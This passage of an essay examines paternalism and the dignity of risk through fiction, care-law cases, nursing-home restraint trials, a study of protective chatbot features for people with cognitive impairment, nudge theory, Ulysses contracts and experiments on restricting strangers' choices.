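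Some philosophers reply that experts' intuitions deserve more trust than students'. Training may help people notice what they are meant to ignore in a thought experiment. But philosophers have also spent their lives outside the machine, as far as they know, so they have the same reason to favour staying out.

### Would the protected people want to leave?

We can easily apply the reversed question to the stories by imagining a woman who grew up under the humanoids. She has never driven a car, and nobody she knows has died in an accident. Then she learns that people on another planet drive themselves, and that thousands of them die doing it. She might well stay at home, and she might think the drivers were mad. Readers who shudder at her life have to consider how much of their reaction comes from being used to cars.

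This weakens the argument that a fully protected life must be bad because it repels us. The argument from dignity holds up better because it doesn't depend on which life people prefer. De Brigard offered his participants a choice, and those who stayed in the machine exercised as much authority over their own lives as those who left. The citizens of the World State never got that choice. A woman who would have chosen the humanoids' protection can still object that they never asked her, just as Angus could object to his brother's help with a plan he would have accepted.

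However, the same bias could affect judgments about standing. People who grew up deciding things for themselves may feel insulted by a loss that others would never notice. The experience-machine studies don't test this, because they asked which life people would choose, not whether anyone had wronged them. An experiment could test it by asking people to imagine that they had always lived under a protector, and then asking whether they would have a complaint against it.

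### The welfarist reply

Welfarists, who think that only people's welfare ultimately matters, can explain the horror of these worlds without mentioning standing. They can say that the worlds repel us because they are bad for the people in them. The protectors promised welfare but provided only safety or only pleasant feelings. Tocqueville's citizens lose their mental vigour, the Inquisitor's subjects are deceived, Huxley's characters have shallow pleasures and no deep attachments, and Underhill has nothing left to do.

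This is a good explanation of much of what seems wrong. If someone rewrote "With Folded Hands" so that Underhill kept his workshop, his daughter kept up her music, and the humanoids stepped in only when he was about to electrocute himself, the story would lose most of its horror. The machines could still overrule him whenever they liked, so the horror probably doesn't come entirely from his loss of authority.

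The reply is strongest when welfare includes choice itself. Mill thought that choosing is part of a good life, and a welfarist can also include truth, friendship, achievement and having a life of one's own. A protector who understood this would count every interference as a loss to the person protected. It would let people climb, marry badly and mend their own doors, unless the harm it prevented would be worse for them than losing the choice. On this view, the humanoids protect people badly because they have a poor idea of what is good for human beings.

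A protector like this would also need force less often, because the more a protector knows, the more often a warning is enough. If the park's managers had known about the falling block, they could have told Rosa, and she would have chosen to stay at home. The Inquisitor and Mond can't rely on warnings because they depend on people not knowing things; Mond, for example, keeps the Bible locked in a safe.

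### A guardian that counts choice

A warning doesn't protect someone who understands it and goes ahead anyway. Suppose a guardian watches over Ines, a competent adult who makes 10,000 choices a year. The guardian is never wrong about her welfare, which includes the value to her of making her own decisions. This year it overrides three of her choices, each of which concerns only her, and lets the rest stand. Each time, she loses 5 units of welfare because the choice is no longer hers and gains 8 because she avoids some harm. She ends the year 9 units better off than she would have been without the guardian.

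On the rich idea of welfare, Ines has suffered no further loss, because the sum already includes the value of choosing, her annoyance and any damage to her character. If she still has a complaint, it must be about something other than her welfare. A welfarist will say that she has none, and that people who feel otherwise are imagining a guardian that sometimes gets the sum wrong. This is a serious point, because the officials and relatives who have made decisions for us have all sometimes been wrong, and it is hard to set that experience aside.

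But suppose Ines tells the guardian to stop. A welfarist guardian has already taken into account how much she minds, so her objection changes nothing. Darwall would count her demand as a reason to stop in its own right. Ines could also point out that she made the other 9,997 choices only because the guardian let her. It examined each one and found that leaving her alone would do her more good. If she had been a slightly worse judge of her own interests, it would have let her make fewer choices herself.

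The size of the disagreement depends on what the three choices were. If the guardian stopped her from drinking a fatal dose of poison to win a small bet, most people would think it did the right thing, and the view that overriding people is a pro tanto wrong allows for that. If it stopped her from taking up a demanding career because a quieter one would make her life go 3 units better, many people would side with her even though they accept the figures. A welfarist has to say that these people are mistaken or don't really believe the figures.

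## The right to take risks while in care

Care homes differ from the case of Ines, a competent adult whose guardian never makes a mistake. Staff decide when residents may go out and whom they may see, they sometimes get it wrong, and some residents can't judge the dangers for themselves. An argument based on a competent adult's authority covers these residents only in part. But people who work in care also talk about the "dignity of risk", the idea that letting people take reasonable risks is part of treating them as full human beings.

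### What Perske saw in Denmark and Sweden

The phrase "dignity of risk" goes back to Robert Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972). Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska, and had studied services in Denmark and Sweden on an award. His vocabulary is obsolete. In *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk* (2022), Rosemarie Garland-Thomson notes that it makes a bioethicist wince today, and that a 2010 American law replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability".

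In Stockholm, Perske found youth clubs whose members were college students and young people with intellectual disabilities. To become full members, the disabled young people had to learn to travel alone from home to a clubroom in the city centre. Sometimes the organisers took a group to an unfamiliar part of Stockholm for the evening and left them to find their own way back, so they had to ask strangers for directions and work out which bus to catch.

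In a workshop in Örebro, a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome was operating a punch press ten to twelve feet high, which could have crushed his hand. At another workshop nearby, fifteen deaf workers with intellectual disabilities were using heavy lathes. Their foreman told Perske that ordinary workers can hear when a machine is about to break and fly in their faces, so he had taught these men to watch for it instead.

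Perske also kept coming across spiral staircases in the homes where disabled people lived, although a fall down one could kill. He contrasted them with the "super-safe" buildings that architects usually designed for such residents. Some local governments demanded an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring when a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, but not when a family of the same size did. Perske concluded that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

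He gives no accident figures and says only that the workers "for the most part" met their foremen's expectation that they would stay safe, so his article is poor evidence that these risks were as small as he thought. He defends only a "fair and prudent share" of risk for disabled people, suited to what they can do.

### Would the objection survive harmless protection?

Perske claims that overprotection stunts people's development, lowers them in other people's eyes, and denies them an ordinary human life.

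The claim about development resembles Mill's view that judgment grows stronger with use. Someone who has never taken a bus alone hasn't learned what to do when it goes the wrong way. In *Dignity of Risk*, James Meadours, a disability rights campaigner, and Bill Gaventa still give this as a reason for letting disabled people take risks. They add that taking risks gives people the chance to build an identity and a sense of agency.

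Perske supports the claim about other people's opinions with a story about a boy called Billy, who wandered away from an institution in freezing weather. Two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, asked to join the search and had to wait while a staff member sought permission. Ray and Elmer found him, and the staff then realised that about 75 other teenagers in the institution might have helped too, if anyone had ever let them do such things.

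Suppose a home kept its residents indoors but used films and practice streets to teach them everything they would have learned outside. The objection that protection harms their development would no longer apply. The objection about reputation might still apply, since neighbours who never see the residents out alone may think they are helpless, but the home could perhaps correct that impression by telling the neighbours what the residents can do. The objection that the residents are missing an ordinary life would apply in full, because they still couldn't go out for an evening as other people their age do.

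This remaining objection is about equality more than authority. If Sweden banned spiral staircases in every house, everyone would lose a choice, but nobody would be treating disabled people as a lower class of human being. The objection covers people whom Feinberg's theory leaves out, because a person doesn't have to be competent to be entitled to live much as others do.

It also has limits. Perske thought it dehumanising to redesign a machine solely because a disabled worker would use it, but only if that worker could use the ordinary machine as safely or as well as anyone else. When abilities differ, extra protection isn't necessarily an insult. If a home's residents can't get down the stairs unaided, there is good reason to install special exits. Ordinary risks may also be too high for everybody, as factory risks often have been.

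Garland-Thomson, who was born with unusually formed hands and arms, interprets Perske's "risk" as the exercise of autonomy. This fits some of his examples, such as Bö and Marie, two workers with spastic paralysis who were in love and planned to live together. The professionals around them helped with the plan. It fits the clubs less well, because on some outings the leaders arranged to be "called away" so that members would have to look after themselves. The leaders did this for the members' good but without their agreement, which is also paternalism, although it exposed people to risk instead of shielding them from it.

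### MM and her partner

English courts have had to decide how much risk people in care may take when they can make some decisions but not others. The best-known case is *Local Authority X v MM* (2007). It concerned MM, a woman with paranoid schizophrenia, a moderate learning disability and poor cognitive functioning. According to Peter Bartlett's *Capacity, Best Interests and Sex*, she had been in a relationship with a man, KM, for about fifteen years. He moved from place to place, had been violent to her, and encouraged her to avoid psychiatric services.

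In March 2006 she moved into supported accommodation. She then left with KM for long periods, apparently sleeping rough and going without her medication. The police brought her back that July, dishevelled and in worse mental health. In October she was aggressive to staff and other residents, and the authorities detained her under the Mental Health Act. She settled only after moving to another placement in 2007.

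The council asked the court to rule that she should live where it decided and see KM once a month for two hours under supervision. By the time of the hearing, it had agreed to up to four hours a week. According to CASCAIDr's *Re MM (an Adult) 2007 EWHC 2003 (Fam)* (2017), the council's reasons for limiting contact were that KM had used earlier visits to undermine her placements, that she had sometimes failed to return, and that he had made remarks likely to distress her.

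The judge, James Munby, considered each kind of decision separately, asking whether MM could understand what it involved. He found that she could not decide where to live, whom to see, whether to marry or how to manage her money, but that she could consent to sex. He ruled that she should go on living apart from KM, although she wanted to live with him. But she was to have at least four hours a week with KM, unsupervised, and the council had to make it possible for them to continue their sexual relationship, for example by providing a hotel room. The council had this duty because it had housed her somewhere KM was not allowed to visit.

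*What good is it making someone safer* (Kitzinger, 2022) quotes in full the reasoning about risk of the judge, Munby. He wrote that wise parents don't wrap their children in cotton wool, and that courts should not always put the physical safety of old and vulnerable people before everything else. He argued that keeping people safe can take away too much of their happiness, and that some manageable risks are worth accepting for the sake of that happiness. He then asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?"

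This is mainly an argument about welfare, weighing MM's physical and mental health against her happiness. Conly could accept every step of it. If MM had been just as happy seeing KM once a month, Munby's question would have given no reason to allow more contact. Someone who thinks dignity includes authority would object to the council's plan whether or not it made MM miserable, at least where it overrode decisions she was able to make.

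Munby considered dignity and legal rights as well as happiness. Edwards Duthie Shamash's *Desert island judgments* notes his concern that a court might save a vulnerable adult from one kind of abuse only to expose her to state treatment that violated her dignity and human rights. He also applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Since MM could consent to sex, he held that a public body needed "particularly serious reasons" to interfere. That requirement comes closer to a right to decide, though it covers only one part of her life.

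Munby's test of her consent protected that right. On Feinberg's sliding scale, KM's violence would have raised the standard her consent had to meet. Munby asked only whether she understood sex, not whether she understood the consequences of having it with KM. The danger KM posed could then count in deciding what was best for her, but not whether she was competent. Bartlett points out that many people will find this odd. The parents of a teenage girl, for example, may think it matters a great deal to her consent whether the man is a nice seventeen-year-old or a nasty fifty-two-year-old.

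Bartlett worries more generally that courts can adjust the test of competence to get the result they want. Munby said that people who don't believe a piece of information don't really understand it. But an experienced doctor who becomes a patient may have good reasons to disbelieve a junior colleague, and other patients may disbelieve carers they no longer trust. If disbelief counts as incompetence, people can lose the right to decide by disagreeing with their carers.

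### Safe and happy, or safe and unhappy

Kitzinger watched a later case in which the same considerations applied. T, a woman in her nineties with Alzheimer's disease and diabetes, had agreed to try a care home in August 2020 and was asking to go home within weeks. She was still there in May 2022. Her council called a trial at home "too great a risk to be borne", partly because carers might mismanage her blood sugar. A friend said testing it was not difficult, and that a district nurse had taught her how. The judge accepted that going home carried risks, but gave most weight to what T had consistently wanted, and ordered a trial return that June.

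T was also extremely unhappy in the home, so her wishes and her happiness were both reasons to let her go. The two don't always coincide. Layba Khan's *Wrapped in Cotton Wool* (2026) describes a hearing in June 2026 about a woman whose parents had protected her through years of serious illness. Mr Justice Hayden said they had created a "cocoon of happiness". The court had to consider whether it was best for her to keep her there or to accept the risks of elective surgery that might give her a fuller and less restricted life.

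Munby's question doesn't help here, because the cocoon made her safe without making her miserable. If welfare is only feeling happy, she has little reason to risk the operation, but it may be worth the danger if welfare also includes doing things and having relationships outside the family. Perske's point about an ordinary life is another reason to consider taking the risk, but it doesn't tell us how much danger is too much.

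### Does restraint keep people safe?

Everyone in these cases assumed that more freedom would mean less safety. Nursing homes make the same assumption when they restrain residents with belts, bed rails or tables fixed across a chair. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites Dutch research in which 80 percent of restrained residents were restrained to prevent falls and injuries from falls. But *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* reports that the share of residents in restraints varied from 4 to 59 percent across 30 German nursing homes.

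If restraint prevents falls, homes that use less restraint should see more falls. *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints* (Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2012) tested this in 36 German nursing homes. Eighteen homes, chosen at random, received sessions for all the nurses, extra training for a few of them, and materials for residents and relatives. The other 18 received brochures and a short talk. Six months later, observers who didn't know which homes had received the sessions visited each home three times in one day and counted the residents in restraints. The homes recorded falls and fractures throughout the six months.

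| Outcome | Homes with training | Comparison homes |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in restraints after six months | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Residents who fell at least once | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Residents with a fracture from a fall | 1.4% | 1.9% |

About 31 percent of residents in each group were in restraints at the start. The difference in restraint afterwards is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in falls and fractures could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that less restraint led to more injuries.

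The newest systematic review, Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* (2023), covers 11 studies of 19,003 people with an average age of about 85. Some of its authors also ran the German trial. Four of the studies tried to change policy across whole homes. These programmes probably reduced the number of residents in restraints by 14 percent, or from 274 to 236 in every 1,000 according to the trade publication McKnight's, and the number in belts by nearly half. The review found little or no effect on falls or injuries, but rates this evidence as low-certainty.

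These averages could hide harm to individual residents. In the German trial, the training spared about 6.5 residents in every 100 from restraint. If going without restraints had raised the chance of a fall by 20 percentage points for each of them, only 1.3 more residents in every 100 would have fallen overall. The trial could not have detected an increase that small, since its results are consistent with anything from 3.5 more residents falling in every 100 to 9.4 fewer. So the evidence counts strongly against the idea that homes need their current level of restraint to avoid a large rise in falls, but it doesn't show that restraint never protects anyone.

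Restraint may even make falls more likely. Cochrane explains that people who spend more time immobile may walk less well afterwards. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia*, a review of research on hospital patients, reports that restraint can also cause fear, anger and humiliation, and that the memories can last long after patients go home.

Restraint that fails to protect people can be condemned without the argument from dignity. It fails Conly's requirement that a coercive measure must work, and any unhappiness it causes is another reason to stop. One trial in Cochrane's review found little or no difference in residents' quality of life, but an average across all residents could easily hide a benefit to the few who were spared restraint. Dignity matters most to the argument when a belt really would prevent a particular resident from breaking a hip, and these trials can't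 identify those cases.

### When respect becomes an excuse

The homes in these trials trained their staff as well as removing the belts, and in some programmes managers gave designated staff extra time to find other solutions. Removing restraints without any of these measures would be a different policy and might well lead to more injuries.

Leaving people to make their own choices would also be cheaper, which is one reason to be suspicious when carers say they are only respecting someone's choice. Imagine Walter, who has moderate dementia and says no whenever a care worker offers him a bath. She writes "declined" in his notes and moves on. After three weeks he has sores. Nobody has asked whether the bathroom is cold, whether he is embarrassed, or whether he would prefer a wash at the basin. Walter refused the baths, but he did not choose the sores, just as the man on Mill's unsafe bridge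 did not choose to fall into the river.

One way to tell respect from neglect is to look at how staff respond when a resident wants something that makes more work for them. If Walter asks for a walk every afternoon and staff always tell him they are too busy, they are honouring only the choices that save them time. Understaffed homes can misuse safety in the same way, since restraining him with a belt also means nobody has to walk beside him.

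MM's history shows what can happen when nobody stops a person from taking risks. She wanted to be with KM, and while she was free to go with him she lost her home, her medication and her health. For that reason, Munby would not let her live with KM again. It would be hard to say that Munby respected her less than someone who had left her to sleep rough.

In *Risk as a Right*, Lindsay Piper (2025) argues that overprotection denies disabled people the right to take risks and learn from the consequences. This is a good reason to let a club member get on the wrong bus, but a weaker reason to let MM risk a relapse, because the illness may take away the judgment needed to learn from it.

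Allowing risk responsibly often takes more work than forbidding or ignoring it, so people who cite the dignity of risk to justify providing less help misunderstand the idea. The foreman in Örebro taught deaf workers to watch their machines. T's return home depended on a live-in carer, nurses who came twice a day and friends who could fill the gaps. MM needed somewhere to live as well as time with her partner.

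### Chatbots for people with cognitive impairment

Software now also restricts people for their own protection. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe) used AI chatbots and health apps. The researchers interviewed 31 of them, asked doctors or relatives about the other 14, and identified five kinds of supportive or protective feature.

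| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited answers | A man who asked whether his dizziness was serious got a list of possibilities and advice to see a doctor |
| Approval by someone else | A man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face recognition |
| Prompts instead of answers | A man who had lost his medicine had to think about whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before |
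| Limits on conversation | A chatbot broke off long chats and suggested doing something else |
| Warnings and controls | An app notified a man that it was recording him |

Some people valued these features. The man who asked about his dizziness trusted the system more because it did not present a guess as fact. But he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A 66-year-old woman complained that the features turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people. Almost all the participants with mild impairment described such conflicts.

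Meng and colleagues connect their study with the dignity of risk by citing *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of Risk* (Tanis and Lewis, 2020), which argues that people with cognitive disabilities should be free to accept risk in return for learning and growth. The man who could not change his own reminder was closer to Perske's point about an ordinary life. He wanted to be "like a normal person" and said this sort of care suffocated him.

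His complaint seems justified unless the reminder was for something like a drug he had to take at a fixed time. The restriction treats a diagnosis as if it settled every decision, whereas Munby asked about each kind of decision separately. Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting protection to the severity of a person's impairment. That would help, but two people with the same diagnosis may still differ in which decisions they can make. The study did not measure whether the features prevented mistakes, so we can't tell from it how much safety people gained in exchange for the choices they lost.

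People with more severe impairment seemed to object much less. One man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about getting so little information, but that it was now "just right for me". He could speak for himself, but all 11 people with severe impairment appear in the study only through their doctors or relatives, one of whom said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues warn that these people may no longer be able to notice or describe what bothers them, though they may also have adapted, or have relatives who deal with the difficulties for them. We can't tell which from their carers' reports.

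## Protection that keeps choice open or rests on consent

The man would have had much less to complain about if the app had only asked whether he was sure he wanted to change his reminder, or if he had set up the second person's approval himself, knowing that he often got times wrong. The question would have left the decision to him, and the approval step would have enforced a decision he had already made. Many opponents of paternalism would accept either arrangement, but it isn't obvious that steering people, or claiming their consent, always respects them.

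### What counts as a nudge

In their book *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and employers steer people without compelling them. They use the term choice architecture for the way a choice is set up, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria or what happens to someone who never returns a form. A nudge is any part of this set-up that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", a definition Sunstein repeats in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018). Warnings, reminders and default rules can be nudges, but taxes, fines and subsidies can't.

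Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is retirement saving. Many American employees never join a pension plan to which their employer would contribute, probably because joining takes some effort. Seminars don't help much, since employees leave them keen to save and then do nothing. Thaler and Sunstein would have employers enrol everyone automatically and let anyone opt out, so that employees who do nothing stay in the plan.

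Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism. It is a form of weak paternalism, because people remain free to refuse and the aim is to make them better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of this standard, and that the book would be less persuasive if it kept to one. The standard is hard to apply to someone who enjoys a cake today and regrets it tomorrow, because her two judgments conflict.

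Automatic enrolment may not be paternalistic under Gerald Dworkin's definition, since an employee who can leave by ticking a box has lost no option. But it could still be disrespectful. Malcolm treated his brother Angus like a child when he bought up the cigarettes, even though he took nothing that Angus had a right to.

### Waldron's worry about being steered

Waldron reviewed Sunstein's later book *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books in 2014. He thought most of the proposals sensible, taken one at a time. But he pointed out that a nudge doesn't teach people to choose better. It leaves their bad habits alone and arranges things so that they produce a good result. He wrote that "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else".

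Waldron's clearest examples involve information that officials select for its effect. Lung cancer will kill between 15 and 20 percent of sixty-year-old men who have smoked a pack a day for forty years. Waldron says regulators avoid this figure because smokers might take comfort in the other 80 to 85 percent. They say instead that smoking raises the risk, without saying by how much. American officials say that alcohol accounts for 31 percent of road deaths. They don't say that people drive drunk about 112 million times a year and that 10,228 people died in such crashes in 2010, or about one death for every 11,000 drives. Both statements are true, but officials chose them to produce the right behaviour, not to help people work out the danger.

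Waldron doesn't accuse Sunstein of recommending this, but he thinks it shows how any nudge can be slightly demeaning. He is talking about dignity as self-respect, a person's awareness of her own worth as a chooser. His complaint about being used as a means is stronger, because it concerns how officials treat people, even if those people don't notice. Like Tocqueville, he worries more about the accumulation of small interventions than about any one of them. He doubts he would want to live in "nudge-world", where officials and salesmen steer almost everything he does.

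### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein answers that nudges preserve people's ability to act for themselves, because people can always choose otherwise, and that labels and warnings even strengthen this ability. He also argues that governments can't avoid nudging, since a website must have some design and the law must specify what happens when people do nothing. If officials are incompetent or corrupt, the right to opt out gives people some protection, so those who distrust government should worry about bans first.

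The philosopher Joseph Heath makes a similar point in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, on the blog In Due Course. Supermarkets usually put the milk as far as possible from the entrance so that customers walk past the other goods. A public hospital's cafeteria also has to put something first, and Heath asks whether critics would prefer an arrangement that is bad for the people who eat there. One of his readers adds that it would be odd if officials insulted people by arranging their choices thoughtfully but respected them by doing it carelessly.

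This argument is convincing for defaults that somebody has to set. But many nudges are optional, as Sunstein admits, and having to choose some layout doesn't excuse officials for choosing misleading statistics. A useful test is whether a nudge would still work if officials explained it. Sunstein cites experiments in which telling people about a default, and the reason for it, did not generally reduce its effect. An employer can tell new staff that it enrols everyone because many people who mean to save never get round to it, and that they can leave by ticking a box. An employee who reads this has the information she needs to decide for herself. By contrast, a smoker who learned why officials had left out the 15 to 20 percent figure might reasonably feel manipulated.

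### Are nudges too weak to protect people?

Coercive paternalists such as Conly have the opposite complaint. They see little reason to insist on leaving people free to make mistakes that can ruin their lives. According to Sunstein's recent essay *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes accuse nudgers of "trimming your sails". People can use a right to opt out whether they have good reasons or are about to make a disastrous mistake.

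Sunstein replies that people who reject a nudge may know something about their own lives that officials don't. But he supports compulsory seat belts and social security, so he doesn't disagree with Conly about every ban. His *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) compares the approaches by their effects on welfare. Nudges often do better when people differ in what is good for them. The case for compulsion is stronger when all or most people make the same mistake. If people differ, know the facts and have no relevant biases, there is a good case for leaving them alone.

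In a hypothetical pension plan for 1,000 workers, most gain 10 units of welfare each by saving, but the others lose 20 each because they need the money now. If the employer enrols everyone and lets them leave, a tenth of those who would gain leave by mistake, and half of those who would lose stay in through inertia.

| Workers | Total gain from compulsory saving | Total gain from automatic enrolment |
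|---|---|---|
| 700 would benefit, 300 would lose | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| 980 would benefit, 20 would lose | 9,400 | 8,620 |

Automatic enrolment is better for the first group of workers and compulsion is better for the second. But the sum includes the 20 workers in the second group who lose from compulsion only as a loss of 400 units. Someone who believes in a right to decide would say that the employer has also overruled all 20 about their own money, and that some of the others in the group may object too. The opt-out gives each worker the final say, even though some will use it badly.

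Sunstein also describes a third camp of antipaternalists, including the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who would rather improve people's ability to choose. They call this "boosting", and would teach people about money or statistics instead of enrolling them in pensions. Waldron likewise wished that somebody would make him a better chooser. Heath thinks boosting rarely works, and that Waldron, an Oxford professor, is a poor guide to how other people cope with temptation. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but even if boosting fails as often as Heath expects, it has the advantage of not relying on people staying bad at choosing.

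### Agreeing to restraint in advance

Sunstein suggests respecting people's decisions about whether to choose. If someone would rather not think about pensions, making her choose would override that preference. In one of the lottery experiments, about a quarter of the participants were willing to pay to avoid choosing. But silence is weak evidence of consent, because a worker who ignores a form may be content to leave the decision to her employer or may not have read it.

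Sunstein's favourite example of a nudge is the satellite navigation device. *Escaping Paternalism*, a book quoted in Bet On It's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, objects that drivers almost always adopt these devices themselves. That makes the device a good example of help that respects people, rather than of paternalism. Heath gives more examples of such help. He leans papers against his front door so that he will trip over them in the morning, people who can't resist snacks keep none in the house, and some people ask their partners to hold them to a resolution. Heath thinks all these people govern themselves, even when someone else restrains them.

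The most famous request of this kind is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he begs. Philosophers therefore use the term "Ulysses contract" for an agreement in which a person asks others to ignore their later refusal. Some people with bipolar disorder sign one while they are well, asking doctors to treat them at the first signs of mania even if they refuse. Gamblers can do something similar through self-exclusion schemes. Britain's GAMSTOP lets people bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early.

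Paternalism requires acting without a person's consent, so it isn't obviously paternalistic for gambling websites to enforce a ban that a gambler requested for herself. But her consent is harder to judge if she agreed to the ban in January and objects to it in March. There is good reason to give more weight to her January decision, because she made it calmly, foresaw that she would want to reverse it, and asked others not to let her. If the websites let her in whenever she pleaded, she would have no way to commit herself to such a decision, and she would have less control over her life.

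Sometimes a person's later refusal deserves more weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, because his ideals have changed and not because a craving has clouded his judgment. If his wife refuses, she enforces the considered view he held when he was young over the considered view he holds now. Similarly, after eight months the gambler might be well and simply want to join her sister's birthday party at a casino.

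A long ban could allow for a considered change of mind by letting people leave after a delay of, say, two weeks, since a sudden urge is less likely to last that long. But advance consent protects only people who sign up, and those who most need protection may never do so. It also can't justify a law that binds everybody.

### Insurance that rational people would buy

In his early essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin tried to extend Ulysses' reasoning to laws. People know that they are sometimes ignorant, careless or weak-willed. Some decisions are dangerous and can't be undone, and everyone needs certain goods, such as health, whatever else they want. He concluded that it would be rational for people to let the state restrain them in some of these cases, within limits, and compared such laws to "social insurance policies".

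Whether a rational person would buy an insurance policy depends on its price. Suppose a law overrides a certain kind of refusal. One in 20 of Vera's refusals would be a mistake that lowers her welfare by 100 units, and she loses 4 units whenever the law overrides one that isn't a mistake. On average, the law saves her 5 units per refusal and she loses 3.8, so she should want it. Karl is more careful, and only one in 50 of his refusals would be a mistake. The law saves him 2 units per refusal and he loses 3.92, so he should not want it. Unlike an ordinary insurance policy, the law applies to him even if he doesn't want it.

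Dworkin's argument therefore works best for slight restrictions that prevent grave harm. If Karl lost only half a unit each time because of the law, he too would be better off with it. Fastening a seat belt may be like this for nearly everyone. It is much harder to say that all rational people would agree to be stopped from climbing alone or smoking, because they disagree about how much these activities are worth.

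### When the person actually refuses

Karl may still say no to the law even if he would gain from it. Heath says what matters is whether people "would endorse" a constraint, but one of his readers replies that this isn't the same as actually endorsing it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about political theory, writing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody can ask the person what they want. A surgeon treating an unconscious man after a car crash may assume that he would agree to the operation, because most people would and he has given no sign that he wouldn't. If she finds a signed card in his wallet refusing blood, she has his actual answer and can no longer assume that he would consent to a transfusion, even if most patients would.

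The claim that someone would agree if they were rational is also ambiguous. It might mean that they would agree if they kept their own values and thought clearly. A motorcyclist who leaves his helmet at home because he is late for work may well agree in this sense, and we could check by asking him that evening. But Rosa, the solo climber, has already thought clearly and still wants to climb. The park's managers can claim her hypothetical consent only if "rational" means valuing safety as much as they do. They would then be replacing her values with theirs and calling the result her own choice, which adds to the insult.

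So hypothetical consent doesn't answer the complaint of a competent adult who refuses, though it can help justify a law. If nearly everyone bound by a law would accept it by their own values, lawmakers are not relying on a private idea of the good life, and Karl's objection is weaker than Rosa's. He can still say that nobody asked him. His hypothetical agreement might help outweigh the wrong of overruling him, but it doesn't erase it.

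### Informing a stranger or removing the option

Appeals to hypothetical consent also require someone to judge correctly what another person would want. Economists have studied these judgments by letting people control a stranger's options.

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, ran two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. In the first, each of 8,004 participants could intervene in a stranger's choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. They knew that the stranger preferred the $4 but was about to take the gamble because of a mistake about the odds. Some participants could tell the stranger the true odds, and others could only remove the gamble.

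| Why the stranger was mistaken | Told the stranger the odds | Removed the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated the odds wrongly | 85.9% | 33.5% |
| Received the wrong odds | 87.5% | 30.0% |

The stranger would end up with the $4 either way, so the expected result can't explain the difference. It mattered little whether the mistake was the stranger's own fault, and Republicans decided much as other people did.

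Bartling and colleagues call removing the gamble a hard intervention, but in Feinberg's terms it is soft paternalism, because the stranger's choice rests on a factual error. The participants who could only remove the gamble were in the position of Mill's officer, who has no time to warn the man on the unsafe bridge. Mill thought the officer should seize the man, but about two thirds of these participants did nothing. The stakes were much lower in their case, since they were risking $4 of a stranger's money rather than his life.

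Some of them may have left the gamble available because they thought it was better for the stranger, rather than out of respect for his freedom. In the second experiment, a new group of participants had to assign one of the two payments themselves, and only about 70 percent gave the stranger the $4 he preferred. From these results, the researchers estimated that 34.4 percent of people would help only in ways that leave the choice open, while 52.9 percent look only at welfare. The second figure includes 17.5 percent who seem to have thought the gamble, which pays $5 on average, was better for the stranger, whatever he wanted.

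According to Bartling and colleagues' summary, a revised 2025 version of the paper still puts the groups at about a third and a half. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues' *Paternalism Across the World* covers about 60,000 people in 58 countries. Overall, people preferred soft paternalism to hard paternalism, though attitudes varied widely both between and within countries.

### Imposing one's own ideals

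Many people restrict others when they disapprove of a choice. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had participants decide which of three payment plans a stranger could choose from. When the patient plan paid nothing now and 15 euros in six months, 15 percent of participants withheld a plan that paid 2 euros now and 9 later, and 31 percent withheld one that paid 4 now and 2 later. They could have advised the stranger against these plans instead. Removing a plan didn't spare the strangers temptation either, since they ranked all three plans without knowing which were available.

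Most participants who imposed restrictions believed they were helping. They became slightly stricter when every payment was in the future, although a wish to protect strangers from the temptation of immediate cash should have made them more lenient. Patient participants also demanded more patience from strangers than impatient participants did, so people were imposing the choices they admired and made themselves, rather than guarding others against weaknesses they had themselves. They gave some weight to the strangers' views, and were stricter with those who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than with those who were content.

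Participants also wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did. As a result, patient and impatient participants expected their rules to stop about the same number of people, although the patient ones had made stricter rules. The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory, where people who drank little were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

Similarity between protector and protected also seems to matter. Brütt and Ernst (2025), in *Far from free*, repeated the design with 600 Americans, who removed 24 percent of the options on average. Participants restricted people like themselves about as often as people unlike themselves. But with people unlike themselves, they relied more on their own preferences and less on what they thought the other person wanted. This finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it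 holds, it is a reason for concern about care managers or legislators who have little in common with the people they protect.

### Safe options and waiting periods

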